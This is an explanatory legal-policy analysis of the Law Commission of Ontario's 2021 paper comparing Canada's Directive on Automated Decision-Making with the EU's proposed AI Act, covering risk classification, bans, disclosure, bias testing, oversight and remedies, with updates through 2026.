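# The Law Commission of Ontario's 2021 comparison of European and Canadian AI regulation

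## What is the paper, and which two sets of rules does it compare?

The Law Commission of Ontario's *Comparing European and Canadian AI Regulation* (2021) compares two early attempts to write binding rules for artificial intelligence. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive) is an internal rule of the federal government, in effect since April 2019, for systems that make decisions about people or help officials make them. The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 (the Commission proposal) was a draft AI law for the European Union, which the EU amended and adopted in 2024 as the AI Act. The paper appeared in November 2021, when the Directive was the only comprehensive set of AI rules in Canada and the Commission proposal was still before the EU's legislature.

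The Law Commission of Ontario wrote the paper with the Research Chair on Accountable Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context. The Law Commission, based at Osgoode Hall Law School, York University, in Toronto, is an independent agency that studies the law and recommends reforms to Ontario's policymakers. The Research Chair, led by Céline Castets-Renard at the University of Ottawa, does comparative work on Canadian, European and American law. They set out to compare the European Commission's proposal with the Directive, assess the strengths and weaknesses of each, and identify what Canadian policymakers can learn from the European approach. The last aim shapes the other two, and some of the paper's sharpest passages concern things that Europe proposed to regulate and Canada did not.

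The Law Commission had already examined the Canadian rules seven months earlier in *Regulating AI*, an issue paper by Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay (2021) on how Canadian governments should regulate their own use of AI. It did not cover the private sector. Thomas and colleagues praised the Directive as sophisticated but found it too narrow, and they wanted legislation as the foundation, supplemented by directives and ethical guidelines. For the European Commission's plans they had to rely on a White Paper of February 2020, which proposed new legal duties for "high-risk" applications only. They rejected that split between high and low risk and preferred the Directive's four grades. The issue paper appeared on 14 April and the European Commission's proposal, which made the White Paper out of date, on 21 April, according to a webinar notice, Mondaq's *Deep Learning AI Regulation Comes Into Focus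 Two Part Series* (2021). In June Nye Thomas, the Law Commission's executive director, discussed the draft with the head of the European Commission's AI policy unit on a panel described in Mondaq's *Responsible AI*. The November paper reuses much of the issue paper's account of the Directive, in places word for word, and adds the European proposal, which also covers the private sector.

### The Directive

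The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that manages the federal public service, issues the Directive. The version current in November 2021 is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) (the 2021 text). It aims for departments to use automated decision systems in ways that reduce risks to Canadians and federal institutions and lead to more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions. Decisions must also respect procedural fairness, the common-law duty of public decision-makers to give notice, a hearing and reasons in proportion to what is at stake. Before putting a system into production, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the department's duties increase with the level.

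The Law Commission of Ontario and the research chair say the Directive puts much more weight on protecting rights than on promoting an AI market. That is a fair contrast with the European draft, but the Directive's objective includes efficiency as well as risk. Thomas and colleagues were closer to the text in April, when they described the Directive as an attempt to align innovation with public trust and the protection of rights.

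The Directive is not a statute. The Treasury Board issued it under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, and departments must comply or face whatever measures the Board thinks appropriate under that Act. People outside government cannot enforce it. The paper quotes the law professor Teresa Scassa, whose *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021) is a critical study of the Directive: "Directives do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations." If a department uses an automated system to refuse someone a benefit and never gives the explanation the Directive requires, it has broken an internal rule, but the applicant cannot sue it for that. Thomas and colleagues note that people can still challenge such a decision under ordinary law, for instance as discriminatory or under the general principles of administrative law.

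The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair write that the Directive came into force on 1 April 2020, which is a year too late. Under section 1.1 of the 2021 text, it took effect on 1 April 2019, with compliance due by 1 April 2020. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) also date it to 2019 in *Doing Business In... 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners. The error probably comes from the issue paper, where Thomas and colleagues wrote that the Directive "effectively" came into force in April 2020. That wording is defensible, since departments had a year to comply and the rules apply only to systems they developed or procured after 1 April 2020. Omitting "effectively" understates Canada's lead by a year. The Directive took effect about ten months before the White Paper and two years before the European Commission's proposal, though compliance had been compulsory for only nineteen months when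 the paper came out.

The paper's main complaint about the Directive concerns its coverage. The 2021 text applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client. An administrative decision, in turn, is one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This leaves out:

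- provincial governments, municipalities and other local public bodies, such as school boards, hospitals and child welfare agencies
- private companies
- most police services
- national security systems
- systems that departments developed or procured before the cut-off date of April 2020
- systems still in a test environment
- systems that provide no external service, such as a tool that a department uses only to manage its own staff
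- agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, and various agencies and Crown corporations, unless they sign an agreement to adopt the rules

Two of these items need qualification. The paper describes the older systems as those already in production when the Directive took effect, but section 5.5 uses the date a department developed or procured the system, so a tool finished in 2019 and launched in 2021 would also fall outside the Directive. On policing, the Law Commission of Ontario and the chair infer from the words "administrative decision" that even the federal government could adopt predictive policing, facial recognition or risk scores for bail without having to comply. According to an endnote, however, the Directive could apply to some aspects of policing by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and to some decisions of the federal prison service and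 the Parole Board.

On coverage, the paper also quotes Scassa's point that officials make many choices that affect people's lives but never formally count as decisions. For example, a program that suggests where inspectors should look first makes no decision about any client, but it may matter a good deal to the people they visit.

The paper groups two kinds of gap in the Directive under the heading of limited scope, although they call for different remedies from different bodies. The Treasury Board manages only the federal administration, so covering a city police force or a bank would take federal or provincial legislation. The Board wrote the clauses on national security, older systems and external services, and can rewrite them itself. It has revised the Directive since the paper appeared (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last modified in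 April 2023).

### The Commission proposal

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanies the draft, gives four aims. AI systems on the EU market should be safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights. Businesses should have enough legal certainty to invest. Authorities should enforce existing law more effectively. And a single market in lawful, safe and trustworthy AI should develop without splitting into separate national markets.

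The word "directive" means different things in Canada and the EU. Canada's Directive is an instruction from the centre of the Canadian government to its own departments. In EU law, a directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own legislation, while a regulation applies directly in every member state from a set date. The European Commission chose a regulation because it wanted the same definition of AI, the same bans and the same classification of systems across the EU.

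In 2021, however, the European text was not yet binding. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, still had to agree on it on an equal footing, according to the Parliament's summary of the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Under the draft, the rules would apply 24 months after they entered into force. The paper therefore compares a rule that officials already had to follow with a draft that could still change.

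The legal basis explains much of the draft's character. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the European Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures for the internal market. The Commission argued that some member states were already considering national rules on AI, and that divergent rules would fragment the market and leave both makers and users of AI systems unsure of their obligations. Because AI products and services circulate across borders, it said, only common rules could prevent this. A second basis, Article 16 on personal data, supports the restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification.

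From this, the Law Commission of Ontario and the chair conclude that the proposal mainly aims to organise the AI market and set duties that apply before a product goes on sale, and that it does not aim to recognise rights of the people on whom the systems will be used. The proposal's structure supports this conclusion well, since most of the obligations fall on the provider, the body that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The conclusion is slightly unfair to the proposal's stated aims, because the first of them includes fundamental rights, though as something that existing law already protects.

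The EU rules clearly differ from Canada's in whom they cover. Providers and users may be companies, individuals or public authorities, so a welfare office and a bank would come under the same regulation. A user is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The rules would apply to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, to users inside the EU, and to providers and users elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. The paper points out that a Canadian company selling an AI product into Europe would have to comply. So would a company that kept its system in Canada and delivered only the results to Europe.

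The draft has few exclusions. It leaves out systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements with the EU or its members on law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The paper's description of a third exclusion is too broad. According to the paper, the proposal would not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex II, including toys, medical devices and machinery. Article 2(2) of the draft lists only eight acts, all on transport, such as the rules for aircraft, cars and railways. The draft still covers toys, medical devices and machinery, and its requirements become part of the conformity assessment that these products must already pass before they go on sale.

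### Two definitions of the technology

The Directive defines automated decision systems by their function, and includes "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". It lists techniques, from rules-based systems and regression to neural nets, as examples. The 2021 text separately defines artificial intelligence as information technology that performs tasks ordinarily requiring "biological brainpower", but the clauses on scope do not use that term.

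The Commission proposal starts from how developers built the software. An AI system is software that uses at least one technique from a list in Annex I and that can, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs which influence its environment. The outputs may be content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Annex I has three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, including deep learning
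- approaches based on logic and knowledge, including expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and methods of search and optimisation

The European Commission could amend this list as technology and markets changed.

The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair welcome the breadth of this definition because people affected by a system should not have to find out which technique it uses to know whether the law protects them. Machine learning is popular now, but other methods may overtake it. Simple expert and statistical systems are usually easier to explain than machine learning, but they are just as capable of discriminating by age, race, gender or disability, and public administrations use them more often. A law confined to machine learning would therefore have missed many of the systems governments use. The paper also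 approves of including "content" among the outputs, because the word covers deepfakes, which carry risks of manipulation for individuals and for democracy.

Most of these arguments are sound, but only the last identifies a real difference between the two texts. The Directive's definition also covers rules-based systems and regression. It is arguably more neutral about technology, since it would cover a new technique without anyone having to amend a list. It does not cover software that generates text or images without helping to make a decision.

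The difficult word in the Canadian rules is "assists". Thomas and colleagues reproduce a list from federal officials of seven things a system might do, from presenting relevant information to a decision-maker to making the final decision. They had no doubt about the upper end, where a system recommends options or decides. Systems in the middle match data from different sources or produce scores and classifications. They include some of the most disputed tools in use, such as those for detecting welfare fraud or screening families in child protection, even though these functions sound innocuous. Thomas and colleagues insisted that any definition include them.

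The European draft's definition of AI takes in far more systems than the Directive covers. But according to the European Parliament's summary, the draft would leave the vast majority of AI systems unregulated, including spam filters and video games, because they pose so little risk. The Directive imposes some duties on every system it covers, even at the lowest impact level.

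## How does each set of rules sort systems by risk, and what does each ban?

Both sets of rules impose stricter duties where the risk is greater, but they differ in who judges the risk. In Canada, the department that wants to use a system answers a questionnaire, and the answers determine the system's impact level. The European Commission's proposal settles most of the question in advance by listing the practices it would ban and the uses that count as high-risk.

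### The Canadian questionnaire

The Law Commission of Ontario and the research chair count about 60 questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the senior official responsible for the program must complete. Some concern the project, such as whether the area attracts frequent litigation and whether the clients are particularly vulnerable. Others concern whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is hard to explain, and whether it will assist or replace a human. The department must also estimate how the system would affect people's rights, health and economic interests and the environment, how long the effects would last, and whether they could be reversed. Finally, it reports its safeguards, such as testing the data for bias or keeping an audit trail.

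The tool then produces a report with the impact level and the duties that go with it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines the levels by the severity of the likely impact and by how lasting it tends to be. Two of the duties show how the requirements rise:

| Level | Likely impact | Usual duration | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system | No one |
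| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | The system | No one |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A human only | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | A human only | The Treasury Board |

These descriptions leave much to judgement, because the severity and duration of an effect can suggest different levels. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may miss the rent this month, even if an appeal later restores every dollar. In the 2021 text, decisions at a given level only "often" have effects of the stated duration, so severity seems to count for more. The department must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change, and publish the final results. But the official who answers the questions works for the body that wants the system, and the 2021 text includes no separate step for an outsider to confirm the level.

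### The European tiers

The Commission proposal has four tiers. At the top are the practices that Article 5 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) would ban:

- subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability, with the same likely result
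- social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting
- police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions

The last item mainly means live facial recognition, in which a system compares the faces of passers-by with a database.

A system can be classed as high risk, the second tier, in two ways. The first is under the product safety laws listed in Annex II, if the system is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and they already require an outside body to assess the product. The second is under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The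 paper's summary of Annex III omits biometric identification and instead includes safety components of products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, which belong under Annex II. The paper lists biometric identification correctly in its later discussion of policing.

The third tier carries only transparency duties. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, when a system is detecting their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, and when an image or recording is a deepfake. A high-risk system that interacts with the public would have to meet these duties as well as those for high-risk systems. All other systems fall into the lowest tier, where codes of conduct are voluntary.

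The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair prefer a risk-based approach to a sectoral one, since a system's effect matters more than its sector. But they concede that Annexes II and III work largely by sector, which means the draft never measures the risk of an individual system. A CV-sorting program would be high-risk whether a firm of five people or a national employer used it. Canada's questionnaire can distinguish such cases. The European list is cruder, but a company can look up its system's tier in advance and has less room to argue for a lower one.

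Under the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, legislators restored a duty to register exempted systems in an EU database, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. European classification now involves some self-assessment, as Canada's does, but it starts from a presumption of high risk that Canada's lacks.

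### One benefits tool, three governments

Suppose a Canadian federal department, an Ontario ministry and a welfare agency in an EU member state all buy the same program. It scores each application for income support by likely eligibility, and an officer sees the score before deciding.

The federal department comes under the Directive if it acquired the tool after 1 April 2020. The 2021 text covers systems that "recommend or make" a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains a later version of the rules, lists generating a score about a client and recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit as examples of covered activities. This removes the doubt about whether a bare score counts, which a vendor might otherwise dispute. No rule fixes the tool's level. Level II is defensible if appeals are quick and the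 sums are small, and level III if applicants depend on the money for food and rent. The choice matters because at level II the department could later let the program refuse applications without human involvement.

According to the guide, the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit, is outside the Directive because of the agency's own statute.

The Directive does not bind the Ontario ministry. In November 2021 Ontario was still developing its "Trustworthy AI" framework and had no dedicated AI rules in force, so the ministry would not have had to place the tool in a risk tier or assess its risks under any AI rule before using it.

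The European agency's tool is high-risk because Annex III of the Commission proposal lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. This applies whatever the size of the benefit or the speed of appeals. The AI Act keeps this entry but limits it to "essential" benefits and services. The European Union's *Recital 58* explains that people who apply for such help typically depend on it and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities. The program scores individuals on their personal circumstances, so it almost certainly profiles them, and the vendor could not then use the exemption for low-risk uses.

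The European classification is the most certain of the three, but it has no practical effect yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. If the agency puts the tool into service before then and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the deadline is 2 August 2030. The Canadian department has had to comply with Canada's rules since 2020.

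### Policing as the test

The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair mainly criticize the Directive for naming no prohibited uses and no uses that are high-risk from the start. They call this a major gap that Canada must address urgently. The 2021 version indeed has neither list, and it allows even a system with irreversible effects on people's rights if the department meets the level IV requirements. The closest it comes to a ban is the Treasury Board's power to withhold approval at that level, which ministers would use case by case.

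Police technology shows the difference most clearly. The Commission proposal would forbid European police from scanning the faces of a live crowd unless one of the three exceptions applied. Even then, they would normally have to get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority and limit the time, area and databases searched. Facial recognition on recorded footage would be lawful but high-risk, as would systems that predict whether a particular person will offend or reoffend. Annex III is less clear about predictive crime mapping, which the paper also discusses. A program that forecasts burglaries by street, without profiling any person or group, does not obviously fit the annex's wording.

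In Canada, whether the Directive applied to a police tool would depend on which force used it. The paper doubts that police tools support "administrative decisions", but it concedes in an endnote that the Directive could reach some work of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal prison service and the Parole Board. That concession deserves more weight. Parole decisions fit the Directive's definition closely, because officials make them using powers under an Act of Parliament and they affect a prisoner's liberty. A tool that recommended for or against release would need an impact level, probably a high one. The paper's later statement that the Directive does not include systems in the federal criminal justice system is therefore too strong.

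The federal government has since read its rules fairly broadly. It gives launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision, and it counts using facial recognition to pick out people for additional scrutiny as a covered activity. Neither example mentions the police. National security systems remain formally exempt, although its guide asks departments to comply with as many requirements as they safely can.

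None of this affects a city or provincial police force, so the lack of a list of bans explains only part of the problem the paper describes. But the paper's warning about timing applies to every force. American authorities introduced criminal justice algorithms before comprehensive regulation existed, and an "extraordinary backlash" followed.

The two sets of rules now differ more on crime prediction because the European Union has moved some of these systems from its high-risk list to its list of bans. The AI Act forbids systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

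### The paper's criticisms of the European lists

The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair did not think the European lists good enough to copy. They objected first that Article 5 covered only four practices, each narrowly defined, although many others could be just as dangerous. The EU's legislators evidently agreed, at least in part. The final list, in the European Union's *Article 5* (2024), has eight entries. Besides the rule on crime prediction, the new ones forbid:

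- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to sort individuals by characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation

The legislators also widened the first ban to cover deceptive as well as subliminal techniques, and the second to include exploiting people because of their social or economic situation.

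Two further EU bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. There are now ten bans in place of four, but their practical effect is hard to judge. The first eight became enforceable in August 2025, yet no authority had announced any enforcement action when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reviewed them about a year after they took effect.

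The paper also objected that the draft's ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, when a private company's scores could be equally harmful. In fact, the draft also covered companies that scored people on an authority's behalf, but not companies that did so for their own purposes. The AI Act extends the ban to everyone. It keeps the condition that the score must lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. An ordinary credit score based on relevant financial data is therefore still lawful, though classed as high-risk.

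On facial recognition, the Law Commission of Ontario and the chair accepted two of the three exceptions: the search for specific victims, including missing children, and the prevention of an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They objected to the third, which let police look for suspects in 32 types of crime, including fraud. They attributed the exceptions to pressure from member states that wanted police to have the technology. The draft took the 32 offences from the EU's law on arrest warrants and also required that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned, a condition the paper does not mention.

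The legislators partly addressed this criticism. The AI Act has its own list of 16 types of offence, including murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery, and it raises the threshold to four years. Fraud and corruption are no longer on the list. But the third exception remains, and the ban still applies only to live identification by police. If police search recorded footage the next day, the Act classes the system they use as high-risk but does not ban it.

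The paper criticizes the European Commission for building its high-risk list, Annex III, from systems whose harms were already well documented. It says new dangers would probably be added only after incidents had occurred, and gives "misaligned AI, disloyal AI, general AI" as examples. A misaligned system pursues aims its designers did not intend. It could be dangerous in any sector, so a list of sectors is a poor way to catch it.

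The paper also responds to this criticism, saying that the European Commission could extend Annex III without new legislation by adding new uses within the eight areas and new areas as well. It is wrong about new areas. Under Article 7 of the Commission's draft, the Commission can add a system only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of systems already on the list. The criticism is therefore stronger than the paper suggests. The AI Act keeps both conditions. The Commission must review the list regularly, but adding a new area still requires an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council.

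The legislators dealt with "general AI" separately, in a chapter of the AI Act on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. All their providers must document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, including testing for dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks. The European Union presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. The Act's recitals include problems of control and of alignment with human intent among the risks to consider.

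This answers much of the paper's objection, which was published a year before ChatGPT's release. The new tier depends on what a model can do and how much computation was used to train it, even if no harmful use has yet appeared in any sector. The objection still applies to specialised systems that have badly chosen aims and are built without a large general-purpose model. These are high-risk only if their use appears in Annex III or they are part of a regulated product.

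### When the European tiers apply

The paper's last complaint was that the European rules would take too long to arrive. For the high-risk tier, the delay has been longer than the 24 months in the draft. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most duties for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026. By then the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and postponed it. The timetable is now as follows:

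| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

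In December 2026, the ban on live facial recognition applies to a European police force, but the high-risk duties for searches of recorded footage do not apply for another year. Other older systems, such as a bank's existing credit-scoring program, have no final deadline and come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

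## What must be disclosed, who checks, and what happens when the rules are broken?

Both sets of rules impose duties once a system has an impact level or a risk tier. A Canadian department owes many of its duties to the person it is deciding about, while under the European Commission's proposal, the provider owes most of its duties to its customer (the user) and to the authorities.

### Disclosure

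The Law Commission of Ontario and the research chair count mandatory disclosure among the Directive's main strengths. A federal department must tell people in advance when an automated system will make or help make a decision, explain the decision afterwards, and publish the results of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. At levels III and IV, it must also publish a plain-language description of how the system works, how it supports the decision, what any reviews or audits found, and what data it was trained on.

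The Law Commission of Ontario's 2021 comparison wrongly states that notice is due "regardless of the applicable impact level". Section 6.2.1 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text requires notice "as prescribed in Appendix C", and Appendix C requires none at level I. A program may decide alone at that level, so a person could never learn that a decision about them was fully automated. The explanation at level I can also be general, such as a page of frequently asked questions. From level II upwards, the department must explain every decision that denies someone a benefit or service.

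The paper also quotes an outdated duty to post notice "on relevant websites". The 2021 text requires notice through every channel in use, including mail, telephone and counter service. The quotation probably comes from the original Directive, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) says that a first review in 2020–21 strengthened the transparency rules.

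The paper's statement about level I was still wrong after the Treasury Board amended the Directive in April 2023, because the amended version also required no notice at that level (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2023). The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the fourth review, would make the statement true by requiring notice at all four levels.

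The Treasury Board now appears to have put an altered version of that draft into force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date. In October 2025 the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the web page for the questionnaire, cited a reporting duty in section 6.5.2 that the draft had introduced. It also placed the duty to consult lawyers in section 6.3.12, whereas the 2023 text and the draft both had it in 6.3.10. These section numbers don't show whether the adopted version requires notice at level I.

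The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair also credit the Directive with "a mandatory register". The 2021 text requires only that each assessment be published. During the third review, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat were still asking for a public register of automated decision systems, and for better assessments that were easier to find. The federal government published an AI Register with 409 entries in November 2025. The register can show a journalist or a researcher which tools exist, but someone whose claim has failed still needs the notice and the explanation.

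Article 13 contains the main disclosure duty in the European Commission's proposal. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its user to interpret the output and use it properly, and must come with clear and complete instructions. If a welfare agency buys a program that scores benefit claims, the user is the agency. The vendor must therefore tell the agency how the program works, but Article 13 does not require either of them to tell the applicant anything. The draft's transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems do not cover a program that scores claims without interacting with applicants.

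### Bias

Before launching a system, a Canadian department must develop processes for testing the system's data for unintended bias, and after launch it must monitor the outcomes on a schedule. The 2021 text applied the test only to data and information, although a model's design can also cause it to treat groups unfairly. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced stronger measures on bias, and the 2023 text extends the test to the underlying model. For systems at level II or above, it also requires a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for examining how a project affects different groups. New systems had six months to comply, and existing ones had a year.

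The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair object that the Directive does not explicitly require systems to comply with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms or human rights legislation. They are correct, but the omission has little legal effect, because those laws bind federal departments anyway and the Directive requires departments to consult their lawyers about applicable requirements. The omission may matter more for what departments choose to test. The 2024 draft would have them test for accuracy and for anything that might infringe human rights and freedoms.

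Article 10 of the Commission proposal goes further by requiring that data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the system will be used, so a vendor that trained a benefits tool on claims from one country would have to consider whether claimants in another differ. Few real datasets are complete and free of errors, so the AI Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

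A provider can't check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to that minority, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 10(5) of the draft therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation or encryption. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Bias Detection Loophole*, a commentary on the provisional deal of May 2026 to amend the AI Act, reports that negotiators widened this permission.

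The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair present Article 10(5) as a provision that helps to prove discrimination. It would help a provider find discrimination, which is valuable, but it gives an applicant who suspects discrimination no right to see the provider's results. They also write that Canada has so far been content with ethical rules on data governance. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the Directive, whose duties on data quality and testing bind departments.

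### Who checks

A department must consult at least one qualified expert about a system at levels II and III, and at least two at level IV. The experts may be academics or researchers from a non-governmental organisation, but also government specialists or a vendor under contract. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The 2021 text does not require the department to follow the experts' advice.

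The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair conclude that the Directive permits independent outside review but does not require it. Yet their closing list of elements common to both sets of rules includes a "commitment to external oversight". The earlier conclusion is accurate for Canada, because the strongest check in the 2021 text is approval of level IV systems by the Treasury Board, which is outside the department but still part of the government.

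Since 2023, departments have had to publish the full peer review or a plain-language summary before launch, so outsiders can at least see what the experts thought. The 2024 draft would also have the experts review the impact assessment itself. That review would be useful because the assessment tool's instructions tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for its safeguards also gets 15% off its risk score. With that reduction, a project at 55% of the maximum risk score (level III) would drop to about 47% (level II) and would no longer need a human to make the final decision.

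The first European check is the conformity assessment, which the provider must complete before a high-risk system goes on the market. Under the draft, the provider of a welfare tool would carry out this assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems might need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. A provider of a biometric system could still choose to assess itself if it had applied the EU's harmonised standards.

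External oversight comes mainly after the sale. Providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents, and national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. The Directive lacks this kind of oversight. The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair doubted that this oversight would work soon, because several national bodies and a European board would have to cooperate and most of them did not yet exist.

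The two texts also differ on the role of human judgement. At levels III and IV, the Directive requires specific points of human intervention during the process as well as a human final decision. Article 14 of the European draft is mainly a rule about design. People must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. The paper overstates this as a duty to have someone oversee the system at all times. Canada's rule specifies who decides but does not ensure that the official thinks independently. An officer with a long queue of files could approve every recommendation and still comply.

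### One refused applicant

Suppose a woman applies for income support, the scoring program gives her a low score, and an officer who has seen the score refuses her claim. The table shows what each text from 2021 gives her.

| | Directive, level II | Directive, level III | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool is in use | Yes | Yes, with documentation online | None |
| Explanation of the refusal | Yes | Yes | None |
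| Human final decision | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Help with a challenge | Information on existing options | Information on existing options | None |
| Outside authority supervising the tool | None | None | Market surveillance authority |

In Canada she gets these things only if the program assisted the officer's judgement. According to the Government of Canada's guide to the Directive's scope, the Directive does not cover a system that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. If she were refused on that ground, the Directive would not entitle her to an explanation, though ordinary administrative law might.

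The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair find the Directive much stronger on procedural fairness because its drafters started from administrative law. The impact levels apply the common law principle that duties of fairness grow with the stakes. The questionnaire asks whether the system can produce reasons, whether an audit trail will record its recommendations and identify the authorised decision-maker, and whether clients will be able to challenge the result. The Commission and the chair quote Teresa Scassa, who calls this "procedural fairness by design" because departments build fairness into the system at the start rather than leaving the courts to correct bad decisions later.

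However, the Directive requires departments to provide only "any applicable recourse options", which means telling applicants about appeals or reviews that other laws already offer. It does not create an appeal or review where none exists. The 2024 draft would require options that are timely, effective and easy to access.

The European draft contains almost nothing for her, since it regulates the sale and use of a product. The only appeal the Law Commission of Ontario and the chair found in it is against the decisions of notified bodies, which would mainly matter to companies seeking a certificate. They nevertheless list a "commitment to remedies" among the elements that the two texts share, although on their own evidence the European draft makes no such commitment to the people a system affects. She would still have had rights under other laws. National administrative law usually allows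 an appeal, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, although the officer's involvement might take her case outside that rule.

The legislators filled much of this gap. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, those who use Annex III systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that use credit scoring, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify the groups at risk, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight and the steps they will take if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment resembles the Canadian questionnaire but produces no score. Both duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the other Annex III rules.

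Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Homo Digitalis (2025) examined this right in a study of remedies for automated decisions. *The Right to Explanation*, a peer-reviewed article, finds that a useful answer is hard to give because the systems are opaque, may be biased, and work by correlation. An agency might truthfully tell the applicant that people with her employment history often turn out to be ineligible, and she would still not know what was wrong with her own claim. Unlike the Directive, Article 86 gives her a legal right to an explanation, but she has to ask for it, whereas a Canadian department must send one with the refusal.

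### Fines and liability

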